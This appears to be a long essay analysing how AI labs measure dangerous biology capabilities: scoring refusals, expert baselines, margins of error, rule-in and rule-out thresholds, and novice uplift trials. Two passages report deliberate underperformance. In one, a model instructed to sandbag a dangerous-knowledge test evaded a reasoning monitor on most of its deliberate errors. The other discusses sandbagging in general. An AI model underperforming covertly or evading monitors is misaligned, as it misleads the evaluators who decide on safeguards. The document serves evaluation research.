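Astra's result on the Gryphon set shows how much the scoring rule matters. Its raw score was 63.33% (38 of 60 questions), and its adjusted score was 90% (54 of 60). The adjustment changed 16 answers from wrong to right and left six wrong. An evaluator could also drop those 16 questions and mark the model only on the other 44, which would give 86%. Compared with the experts' consensus, the same set of answers is 17 points lower on the raw score, six points higher with the 16 questions dropped, and ten points higher on the adjusted score.

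Counting refusals as wrong would be a poor way to decide on safeguards. A developer could train a model to refuse dangerous questions, see its score fall below the indicative threshold, and conclude that the model didn't need the safeguards tied to that threshold. Anyone who then got around the refusals could use the model's full ability. The adjusted score avoids this problem, but it assumes that the model would have answered every refused question correctly.

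How we count refusals often doesn't affect whether a model passes, because it matters only when the raw score is below the indicative threshold and the adjusted score is above it. Astra passes the virology test and TroubleshootingBench on its raw scores and fails ProtocolQA on both scores. The Gryphon set is the only one of the four tests where the result depends on how we count refusals.

A later release allows a rough estimate of how Astra would have done on the questions it refused. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) as Astra, with no further training. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. Astra refused 29.2% of the Gryphon questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. With fewer refusals, the raw score rose from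 63.3% to 78.3%, while the adjusted score fell from 90% to 85%.

Out of 60 questions, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 47 right and nine wrong, and the adjustment added four to its score. Suppose the two models gave the same answers to every question they both answered. Then GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 12 questions that Astra refused, and got nine of them right. If Astra would also have got three-quarters of its 16 refused questions right, its true score would be 50 out of 60, or 83%. That is two questions above the consensus, whereas its adjusted score was six above. The estimate is crude because both models' answers vary between attempts, but it suggests that the adjusted score overstated Astra's ability by several percentage points and the raw score understated it by about 20.

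A more direct method is to test a helpful-only version, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra and as OpenAI does for its expert-level tests. This is also useful because refusals can change between versions of a single model. On one of its riskier benchmarks, SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused when OpenAI's separate filters were off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The raw score on that benchmark would have dropped sharply between the two variants even if the model's knowledge of biology had not changed.

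None of these methods would reveal that a model was answering wrongly on purpose, because a deliberate mistake looks like an ordinary one. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because Astra was following instructions, these trials are evidence that it can underperform covertly, not that it does so on its biology tests. Still, an adjusted score is an upper bound only if the model holds back solely by refusing to answer.

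### When the comparison changes

OpenAI has changed what it compares models with on two of the four tests. In the GPT-5.5 card, it described the 54% on ProtocolQA as the "consensus expert baseline". In the GPT-5.6 card two months later, it described the same 54%, from the same 19 scientists, as the 80th-percentile score, and it did so again for Astra. It gave no reason for the change in either card. One of the descriptions is presumably wrong. The newer one seems more likely to be right, because OpenAI would have had to match up differently worded written answers to find a consensus, and it describes no such step.

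The two descriptions support different conclusions about a model that scores 45%. If 54% is a consensus score, the model falls short of the panel's pooled knowledge but might still beat nearly every member. If 54% is the 80th percentile, about four of the 19 scientists scored higher than that on their own, so they also beat the model. We can't tell from either description whether the model beats the median scientist, which most people would want to know first.

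OpenAI changed the expert score it compares its models with on the virology test. In April, it reported that all its models beat 22.1%, which it called the median expert's score. In the GPT-5.6 card, it called 22.1% the mean and used a new indicative threshold of 31%. This threshold comes from SecureBio's paper, in which the 78th-percentile virologist scored 30.8%. OpenAI rounded that to 31% as a "conservative" estimate of the 80th percentile. An expert at the 80th percentile scores at least as well as one at the 78th, so if anything the estimate is a little low, which makes the threshold a little easier for a model to reach.

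OpenAI explained how it calculated the new threshold but not why it wanted one. Perhaps it wanted the tests to be consistent, since ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench now use the 80th percentile as well. The change raised the threshold by almost nine points but did not affect any verdict, because the best models were scoring about 55%. It could have changed the verdict for a model scoring 25%.

The Gryphon set is now the only test where OpenAI's indicative threshold is the consensus score, which is 80%, rather than the 80th-percentile score, which is 63%. Astra's raw score of 63.33% would pass the lower threshold, so the adjustment for refusals decides whether it passes only because OpenAI uses the higher one.

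Smaller changes also make it hard to follow a test from one card to the next. OpenAI used 350 virology questions for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 but 322 for Astra, so the near-identical scores of Sol and Astra come from different sets of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists the Gryphon set as "Biorisk knowledge" and the virology test as "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting", so a reader who searched for the old names would think OpenAI had dropped both tests.

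### One question in sixty

GPT-5.5 Pro was the first OpenAI model reported to score above the expert consensus on the Gryphon set without credit for refusals. It answered 49 questions correctly (81.67%), one more than the experts' 48 (80%).

Sixty questions are too few to support such a fine distinction. They can be treated as a sample from all the questions that Gryphon's experts might have written. A model that could correctly answer 75% of that larger pool would have about a 15% chance of getting 49 or more right on a set of 60. A model that could answer 85% would have about a 10% chance of getting fewer than 48 and failing. For scores around 80%, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and the experts' consensus score also has a margin of error.

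Differences between OpenAI's own models look like noise too. Of the three GPT-5.6 models, Terra got the best adjusted score on the Gryphon set, ahead of the larger and generally more capable Sol, but it still scored lower than GPT-5.5. On the virology test, SecureBio's best result for Sol was 53.5%, while OpenAI's was 55.5%. SecureBio tested pre-release versions and a version without safeguards, so the two results needn't agree exactly, but a two-point difference is too small to rank one model above another.

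Longer tests give more precise results. Astra's adjusted score on ProtocolQA is 49 questions out of 108, about nine short of the indicative threshold. The margin of error is again almost ten points, so Astra probably did miss the threshold, but this is not certain. On TroubleshootingBench, Astra's raw score is 12 points above the threshold. The margin of error there is about eight points, or somewhat more because the questions come in groups of three about the same procedure.

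These margins cover only the error from the choice of questions. The choice of experts adds an error that more questions would not reduce. TroubleshootingBench has 12 experts, and OpenAI wants to estimate the 80th-percentile expert's score. If the 12 were drawn at random from all comparable scientists, each would have an 80% chance of being below the true 80th percentile. The chance that all of them are below it, leaving nobody on the panel as strong as the expert the threshold is supposed to describe, is 0.8¹², or about 7%. With 19 people the chance falls to 1.4%, and with 36 it is negligible.

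Smaller errors are more common. The third-best of 12 randomly chosen scientists, whose score roughly sets the panel's 80th percentile, has about an 8% chance of ranking below the 60th percentile of the whole profession and about an 11% chance of ranking above the 90th. So in roughly one panel in five, a threshold set at the third-best score would reflect the performance of a fairly ordinary expert or an outstanding one. Astra's margin on TroubleshootingBench may well exceed this error, but passing by only two or three points would be very weak evidence. Evaluators also recruit willing experts rather than drawing them at random, which could bias the panel in either direction.

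### When a test stops telling models apart

OpenAI believes that the Gryphon set and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between its models, and is considering retiring both. This is easy to accept for the Gryphon set, where recent models score between 84% and 90% after adjustment. That leaves six to ten questions, some of which may have debatable answers.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each got less than half of TroubleshootingBench right. OpenAI reports that Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 and thinks the difference could be noise. A plateau at 48% could mean that many of the remaining questions are unanswerable as written, for example because several faults would explain the failed result and the answer key accepts only one. It could also mean that the models have stopped improving at this kind of troubleshooting, in which case the test is working and the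 result is reassuring. Or refusals could be hiding the improvement, since Astra's adjusted score is 15 points higher than its raw score. These explanations have very different implications for safety. To choose between them, OpenAI could ask experts to review the questions that every model misses and say whether the official answer is the only reasonable one.

A saturated test can still show that a model has the skill. But if every new model scores well above the indicative threshold, the test does not show how far the model exceeds the experts, or whether it would help a novice more than the previous model did. OpenAI was in much this position with GPT-5.6. It treated all three versions as High, the first time it had done so for the smaller members of a family, based on three tests, two of which might be saturated.

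For GPT-6.2, OpenAI tried some tests that don't depend on experts' scores. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 unpublished results that seven academics obtained in their own laboratories. Because experiments determine the answers, the test can't reward a model for sharing experts' mistakes, and a model's score could in principle keep rising after it passed every expert's. But 21 results is a small sample, and without a human score it is hard to say what a good result would be. OpenAI says it does not yet have an indicative threshold for another new exercise, which simulates several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms.

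### How the experts sat the tests

All these comparisons depend on the experts' scores reflecting what they can do. In its cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra, OpenAI gives the experts' qualifications and, except for the Gryphon set, their number. In describing the four tests, it does not say how long the experts had, whether they could search the internet, how they were paid, or whether each answered every question. Any of these factors could change a baseline by more than the margins discussed above.

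An expert baseline depends on which experts are recruited and which questions they answer. The procedures in TroubleshootingBench come from virology, genetics, microbiology and protein engineering, and few scientists are experts in all four. Suppose a virologist would get half the questions right in her own field and a quarter right in the other three. If the fields had equal numbers of questions, she would score 31% on the whole test. If an evaluator gave her only virology questions, as SecureBio did with its specialists, she would score 50%. Astra's raw score of 48.44% would be far above the first score and slightly below the second.

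Time and pay affect how hard people try, and people, unlike the model, can get bored during a long test. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, each of which requires working through somebody else's procedure. An expert who could solve 45.5% of them with enough time, but who hurries through a fifth of the test and gets those questions wrong, would score 36.4%, exactly the current indicative threshold. A bonus for each correct answer would give her a reason to slow down, which a flat fee does little to provide.

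Models may also get more attempts than experts. Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6's raw score on the Gryphon set came from taking its most common answer over 32 attempts at each question. This makes the result steadier, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. The 80% the model has to beat comes from a vote among different people, who are more likely to make different mistakes. Comparing the model's vote with a vote of experts is arguably fair, but comparing it with one expert's single attempt, as an 80th-percentile threshold would, is less so.

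Of the test conditions, we can see the effect of internet access on a model most directly. SecureBio first reported a score of 61.6% for Astra on another of its tests, World Class Bio. In October, OpenAI corrected the figure to 59.2%, because Astra had used web search while the models in the comparison had not. The 2.4-point correction moved Astra from just ahead of GPT-5.5, an older model that had scored 59.7%, to just behind it.

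Whether the human experts should have internet access depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A would-be attacker has a search engine, so a baseline from experts with internet access shows what the model offers beyond an expert who can look things up. A baseline from experts working from memory measures what they remember, and a model may beat it only because it was trained on more text than they have read. The two baselines should differ little on questions about tacit knowledge, since those questions are meant to cover things that people rarely write down. OpenAI could check this by having a few of its experts take half the test with a search engine and half without.

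Hurried, poorly motivated or mismatched experts lower the baseline, so a model passes it sooner. A company that uses the result to decide whether to add safeguards will err on the side of caution, but citing it as proof that AI has overtaken biologists exaggerates what the model can do.

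## What rule-in and rule-out thresholds can and cannot show

How much a badly set baseline matters depends on whether the evaluator wants to show that a model is harmless or that it is dangerous, because the two conclusions require different tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 distinguishes rule-out tests, which are meant to establish that a model lacks a dangerous capability, from rule-in tests, which are meant to establish that it has one. In both, a model passes by reaching the threshold, so a pass raises concern about the model.

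### Why a pass and a fail carry different weight

A rule-out test measures an ability needed to cause the harm. The written part of a driving test works the same way. Someone who can't recognise a stop sign isn't ready to drive, but passing the test doesn't show that they can handle a car. Similarly, a model that can't work out why a laboratory procedure failed probably can't replace an experienced mentor, but one that can might still be unable to get a beginner through months of practical work.

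A rule-in test has to measure something close to sufficient for the harm, so failing it is little evidence that a model is safe. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about tests he helped develop at Anthropic, gives an extreme example. A model that could guess his password just from looking at him would be very scary, but one that couldn't might still be dangerous in many other ways.

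Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-outs, because rule-ins are harder to run and typically involve trials with human participants. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an essay on this imbalance, criticizes the "weird one-directionality" of tests in which an AI that fails is probably safe but one that succeeds may or may not be dangerous. A model that knows obscure facts about viruses may be unable to troubleshoot an experiment. Even if it can, a layperson may not know what to ask it. As a convincing test, the essay proposes a trial in which non-experts get $50,000, a basic laboratory and three months to make a relatively harmless virus. Half would have an AI mentor and half would have only the internet. This trial would also need a threshold, and the essay leaves open whether a success rate of 5% or 50% should count as alarming.

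### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, quantifies the asymmetry. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the developer's troubleshooting test 95% of the time, and a harmless one would pass 60% of the time.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models in this position are dangerous. Of those 100, 95 pass and five fail. Of the 900 harmless models, 540 pass and 360 fail. So 95 of the 635 models that pass are dangerous, as are five of the 365 that fail.

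Probability of danger after a pass: 95 / 635 = 15%

Probability of danger after a fail: 5 / 365 = 1.4%

A model that passes the test is only one and a half times as likely to be dangerous as it seemed before, while a model that fails is about one-seventh as likely. The test works well for ruling out danger because dangerous models rarely fail it, but poorly for ruling it in because many harmless models also pass.

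Now suppose the developer has a much harder test, which dangerous models pass half the time and harmless ones only 2% of the time. Of the same 1,000 models, 50 dangerous and 18 harmless ones pass, so a pass raises the probability of danger to 74%. A fail lowers it only to 5.4%, because half the dangerous models fail too.

No developer has a set of models known to be dangerous on which to measure these pass rates, so we don't have figures like 15% and 1.4% for real tests. The example shows only which result should change our beliefs more.

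### An expert baseline as either threshold

Using the average virologist's score of 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test as a rule-out threshold assumes that a model must know at least as much as a typical specialist before it can stand in for one. That assumption may be wrong, because a beginner with nobody to ask might get valuable help from a model that is half as good as a virologist. A dangerous model could then score below the threshold and be ruled out. A low threshold, perhaps the score of a weak expert or a good student, is therefore the cautious choice for a rule-out, because fewer dangerous models will fall below it.

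For a rule-in, the cautious choice is a high threshold, such as the best expert or the consensus, because fewer harmless models will exceed it. But even a perfect score on a written test would not justify a rule-in, because a beginner might be unable to act on the model's advice.

Raising a threshold strengthens the case for ruling danger in when a model passes, but weakens the case for ruling it out when a model fails. OpenAI's change to its indicative threshold on the virology test, from 22.1% to 31%, had both effects.

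A developer can also set both thresholds on one test. For two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the novice-level capability and a score above 80% as ruling it in. A score of 65% does neither, so the developer needs other evidence. The less a developer knows about how much ability the harm requires, the wider the gap between the thresholds should be.

### What weak elicitation does to a rule-out

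According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), arguments that a model is safe often assume that a model which doesn't show a capability in tests probably can't cause harm with it. They also often assume that evaluators will see precursors of a dangerous capability before it appears. Both assumptions fail if the testers don't draw out what the model can do.

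In the invented example, suppose clumsy prompting causes a third of the models that should have passed to fail, among both dangerous and harmless models. Dangerous models now pass 63% of the time and harmless ones 40%. A pass still raises the probability of danger to 15%, because both groups lose the same share of their passes. But a fail now lowers it only to 6.4%, instead of 1.4%. Weak elicitation doesn't change what a pass means, but it removes most of the reassurance a fail provides, which is what the developer wants from a rule-out test.

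Differences in elicitation can be large. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* cites a FutureHouse study in which models did far worse than PhD-level researchers at troubleshooting protocols. The humans could use tools and the models couldn't, so the result was less reassuring than a developer might have thought. The paper also cites a software security test on which GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 2%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% when Google's Project Zero team ran it inside a purpose-built testing system. Some of that difference comes from the newer model rather than from better elicitation, but anyone who had treated the 2% as a ceiling on what AI could soon do would have been badly wrong.

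Good prompting and tools may not be enough either. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that developers underestimate the risk unless they also train versions to do as well as possible at a dangerous task. Only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions, and there was limited evidence that it had followed through. The argument is strongest when somebody might steal the model, since a thief could do this extra training too.

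Guessing aside, a test score is usually a lower bound on ability, because a model may miss a question it could have answered if the tester had asked it better. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's policy that any one-time elicitation is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. The critique agrees that tests give a lower bound, but objects that the whole point is to find an upper one.

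The critic is right about what a rule-out needs, but OpenAI is right that a test can't fully provide it, so a developer has to add a safety margin. If it thinks that danger starts at a score of 60%, and that a skilled attacker could get 15 points more out of the model than its own testers did, it should rule out the danger only if the model scores below 45% in its own tests. But the 15 points are a guess, because they depend on techniques that may not have been invented yet.

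Developers can at least reduce the guesswork by testing several versions of a model. Anthropic tested snapshots of Opus 4 from different stages of training, with and without safety training, and gave decision-makers the highest scores any of them achieved. On one of the long virology tasks, the final versions, which had safety training, outscored the helpful-only ones. An evaluator who had assumed that removing refusals always gives the highest score would have reported too low a score.

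A model might also underperform deliberately, which evaluators call sandbagging. GPT-6 Astra did this when OpenAI instructed it to. If a model is able and inclined to sandbag, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) proposes either finding a test that overcomes this or using a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it had tried. The framework's published summary doesn't quantify that bound, and if a model hides its mistakes well, it's hard to see how evaluators could estimate it.

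### Claude Opus 4, test by test

In May 2025 Anthropic reported nine biology tests of Opus 4. Six concerned the novice-level threshold and three the expert-level one. Anthropic calls these ASL-3 and ASL-4 tests, after the safeguards each threshold would trigger. It also reported an uplift trial, whose result was within the acceptable range but too close to the limit to be reassuring.

| Test | Threshold | Bar | Claude Opus 4 |
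|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks (two) | Novice-level | Rule-out below 50%, rule-in above 80% | 83% on one, 72% on the other |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Novice-level | Average expert, 22.1% | Above the bar |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Novice-level | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | Beat experts on 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four biology tasks | Novice-level | Human level on all four | Human level on three |
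| DNA screening test | Novice-level | A viable design that also evades screening | Managed one or the other, never both |
| Expert red-teaming, three days | Novice-level | No fixed bar | More risk at some stages, but critical errors |
| Creative biology | Expert-level | Weak rule-out if level with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45%, against 41% for Sonnet 3.7 |
| Computational biology (six tasks) | Expert-level | A lower and an upper bound for each task | Clearly below the rule-out bar on four |
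| Expert red-teaming, two days | Expert-level | No fixed bar | Some uplift, no overall advance |

On the long virology tasks, one score was above the rule-in bar and the other was in the middle zone. If we take the bars literally, the first score puts Opus 4 over the novice-level threshold, but Anthropic concluded only that the scores increased its concern.

Anthropic's scoring method may justify some of that restraint, because it gave the model credit for the best of five attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 72% chance of at least one success in five would mean only about a 22% chance per attempt. That would fall well short of the "consistent, reliable performance" that Anthropic wants from a rule-in test.

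Anthropic handled repeated attempts differently in creative biology, a set of unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 45%, but it would have scored 81% with credit for the best of 30 attempts. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answer was right. That is reasonable, but it would also apply to the virology tasks unless an attacker could check those attempts more easily. Anthropic was also using the expert-level threshold to rule out a capability, so crediting the best attempt would have been the cautious choice.

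The bar for the weapons knowledge questions, matching or beating PhD specialists on more than 80% of them, suits a rule-in better than a rule-out. A model exactly as good as the specialists would beat them only about half the time, which is roughly how Opus 4 did, with 17 out of 33. Anthropic describes this as well below the threshold of concern, but it is also about the score we would expect from another specialist, and a beginner with a specialist on call is the scenario the novice-level threshold describes. Anthropic puts little trust in the test because human graders marked the answers and the results vary a lot.

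LAB-Bench has a similar weakness. Opus 4 reached human level in understanding protocols, working with DNA sequences and planning cloning, but was far below it in interpreting figures. Since the bar required all four, the model fell short. It isn't obvious why a beginner would need the model to read figures from scientific papers, so this result may not be reassuring. Anthropic also ran the test without search or bioinformatics tools, so the scores may understate what the model could do with them.

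Opus 4 beat the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test, but so did the older Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already judged not to need ASL-3. Once a model that the developer considers safe has passed a test, another model's pass is very little evidence that it is dangerous. Anthropic called the test saturated. Models were still getting most of the questions wrong, but the test was no longer useful for ruling out dangerous capabilities.

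Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte red-teamed the model by questioning it over three days, then gave Anthropic a report instead of a score. They found substantially more risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Both findings can be true, but they don't show how many attackers would get past the errors.

### Data leakage in the computational tasks

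Faculty.ai helped Anthropic build six tasks in which a model had to analyse pathogen data with specialist software, search large databases and fix its own mistakes. Anthropic wanted to know whether models could do this for a pathogen that nobody had studied. While running the tasks, it found that a model could score very highly on some of them by finding the answer in published papers or remembering it from training.

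This is data leakage, and it has the opposite effect to weak elicitation. A leaked answer raises the score without showing the skill, so the score is no longer a lower bound on the ability being tested. For a rule-out, leakage is the less worrying error because it produces false alarms. If a model scores below the bar even with some leaked answers available, the failure still counts. The four tasks on which Opus 4 was clearly below the bar therefore remain good evidence.

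Results on the other two tasks are harder to interpret. Half of the outputs from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were above the lower bound on one task, and a substantial number were on the other. The models may have looked the answers up or worked them out. Anthropic's staff and Faculty.ai's specialists reviewed transcripts manually, and Anthropic concluded that both models were still far from speeding up this kind of work.

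In principle, a single clear fail is enough for a rule-out, however many other tests the model passes, if an attacker can't succeed without the failed task. The four fails may well justify Anthropic's conclusion, but only if somebody has shown that those tasks are necessary and that better tools wouldn't have changed the result.

The remaining expert-level evidence is thinner. A single specialist spent two days with the model and found it about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7. Creative biology had no measured human baseline. SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score about 10%, but Opus 4 and its predecessor had both far exceeded that, so Anthropic compared the two models with each other instead. Anthropic warned that this method can miss gradual gains. If each model scores four points more than the last and the developer calls each result "comparable", five releases add 20 points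 without any one of them raising concern. Anthropic therefore declined to treat the test as a strong rule-out.

### Safeguards without proof

These results let Anthropic rule out the expert-level threshold for Opus 4 but not the novice-level one, so it applied ASL-3 provisionally. The main reason, according to Anthropic's report on the new safeguards, was that Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on key tests. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* adds that the company's policy allowed this precaution even though it had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3.

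TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports the same reasoning from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who said the specific risk was the model helping a novice terrorist.

Anthropic's decision to release Sonnet 4 under the lower ASL-2 standard depended heavily on judgement. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the long virology tasks, between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds on both. Those scores were not low enough to rule out dangerous capability, so Anthropic also relied on other evidence, including Deloitte's finding that the model performed much like Sonnet 3.7 and clearly below Opus 4. Anthropic did not use a formula to combine the results. One team wrote a report, another criticised it, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made the decision.

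Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biology tests of eight companies for the research group Epoch AI. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but thought this was largely because the tests are so uninformative. In their view, low scores on the public tests would be a good sign, but high scores are highly ambiguous. They concluded that Anthropic's decision was largely justified because nobody could rule the capability out.

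Adding safeguards to a model that is probably not dangerous can still make sense if wrongly leaving them out is much worse than wrongly adding them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that leaving a dangerous model unguarded is 20 times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worth having when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 4.8%). The model that passed the rule-out test, at 15%, should get safeguards, and the one that failed, at 1.4%, should not. But if elicitation was weak, a model that fails still has a 6.4% chance of being dangerous and should get them too. Poor testing should therefore make a developer more willing to add safeguards, but a developer that looked only at the failed test would leave them out.

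*Dangerous capability tests should be harder* had warned of a worse outcome, in which models by 2025 or 2026 might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. Models came close to matching experts in this way. Anthropic did act on ambiguous evidence, but its filters and tighter security cost much less than halting development, and the warning also covered measures like a halt.

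Once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to find out whether the model needed them. Anthropic committed to keep evaluating Opus 4, but when it released an update three months later, the *Claude 4.1 System Card* put the "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations" first and listed the ASL-3 tests as additional. Only the higher threshold could still affect the next release decision.

### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

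OpenAI made its first precautionary classification two months after Anthropic, using different reasoning. In April 2025 it judged o3 and o4-mini to be below High in biology, but in July it treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as High. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card explains that earlier models were already close to the High threshold and that this one was slightly better. OpenAI believed that several gains that each looked minor could together take a model across the threshold. This reasoning addresses the problem Anthropic noticed in creative biology, where comparing each model only with the last can hide a steady rise.

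OpenAI's later system cards compare the model's scores with several indicative thresholds, but the number of thresholds a model reaches can't be all that decides whether OpenAI treats it as High. OpenAI treated both GPT-6 Astra and ChatGPT agent as High. GPT-6 Astra reached three out of four thresholds. ChatGPT agent beat the average human on virology questions, but it missed the expert consensus on the Gryphon set and scored below even the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA.

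A simple count of passed tests would also be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer has four tests with independent results, each with the pass rates of the invented rule-out test. A dangerous model would pass exactly three of them 17% of the time, and a harmless one 35% of the time. Passing three out of four would then lower the probability of danger from 10% to about 5%, because one fail on a good rule-out test outweighs three passes. Passing all four would raise it to 41%. If instead the tests measured nearly the same skill, so that a model that passed one would pass them all, four passes would provide no more evidence than one, and the probability would be 15%.

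So OpenAI's approach makes sense only if a model's failure on one test is weak evidence of safety. That is plausible for ProtocolQA, where the threshold is a strong expert's score and a model could help a beginner without reaching it. But then the tests work more as warning signs than as rule-outs. Duvenaud's team met the same difficulty when it tried to combine separate scores for hacking, planning and social engineering into one threshold. It couldn't defend any of the combinations and went on to design different tests.

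OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* acknowledges that the company's assessments rest on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a weapon and can't definitively predict misuse. It says OpenAI is acting early because the stakes are high. In practice, the two companies had much the same policy at the novice-level threshold, since each applied stronger safeguards to a model it had not shown to be dangerous.

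Precaution is far more disruptive at the next threshold up. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model, but for a Critical one it commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. If "we cannot rule it out" triggers that response, a company could have to stop its main project because of an inconclusive test. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a new model, though in cybersecurity rather than biology.

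## Whether high test scores turn into help for real people

Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. Uplift trials test directly whether models help, by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. Only a few have been run, and in the largest one in a real laboratory, the models helped much less than would be expected from their exam scores.

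### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes that laboratory trial. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) Earlier trials had been small, short or both. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston. Four-fifths were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

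The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, textbooks and videos, and read forums but not post on them. The other 77 had all of that plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the automatic filters that normally block dangerous biology requests. Before the random assignment, everyone took a four-hour course on using such models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions from late June to late August 2025. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose their own materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

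The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, a stand-in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and two more completions in the model group would have put it ahead.

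With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and the specialists and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. The control group's actual rate was 6.6%. From that starting point, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting an increase to about 17%. So the result is fairly good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

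The clearest sign of help came from growing cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but it met that standard among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). However, the researchers tested several tasks in two sets of participants, using a test that looks only for a benefit, so one significant result isn't very surprising.

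Hong's group also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI help, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The low end of that interval would mean that AI help made people less likely to succeed. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it gives the best available estimate of the effect's size.

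They also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead on every step except finishing the DNA assembly task, where the control group did better. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps depend on one another, and a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead at every later step. Still, it suggests that the models helped people start the tasks and get further through them, even though this didn't show up in the final count.

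### Wrong advice before the bench work began

One explanation for the result is that novices lacked tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't easily put into words. If so, better models might not help much. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for SecureBio and the research institute RAND, by reviewing the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

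They looked closely at DNA assembly. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to work out which fragments from a bank of 17 would combine into the two required products, and which method to use. This requires comparing sequences, so a model with enough information should be good at it. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed, which made hands-on skill look like the obstacle.

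But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed which fragments they used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA assembly task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right fragments | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Made both products correctly | 12 |

Thirty-one people therefore had plans that could not have worked, however well they carried them out. Among the 29 with a workable plan, the success rate was 41%, about twice the 21% based on the original count.

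If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that same rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right fragments may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have failed later anyway. Seventeen people failed despite having a workable plan, so manual skill, or something else at the bench, still mattered a great deal.

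The transcripts showed that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong's group had also noticed that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. People with models submitted their first requests sooner, but because of these errors they were no more likely to request the right things. This may be why the model group did no better at finishing this task than people without a chatbot.

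The study also complicates the usual account of tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, because a mentor normally teaches sterile technique and how to judge a cell's health. Yet more than half of the control group succeeded without a mentor or a model. Much of the failure in DNA assembly came from a step that people could have done on paper.

### Novices taking the experts' tests

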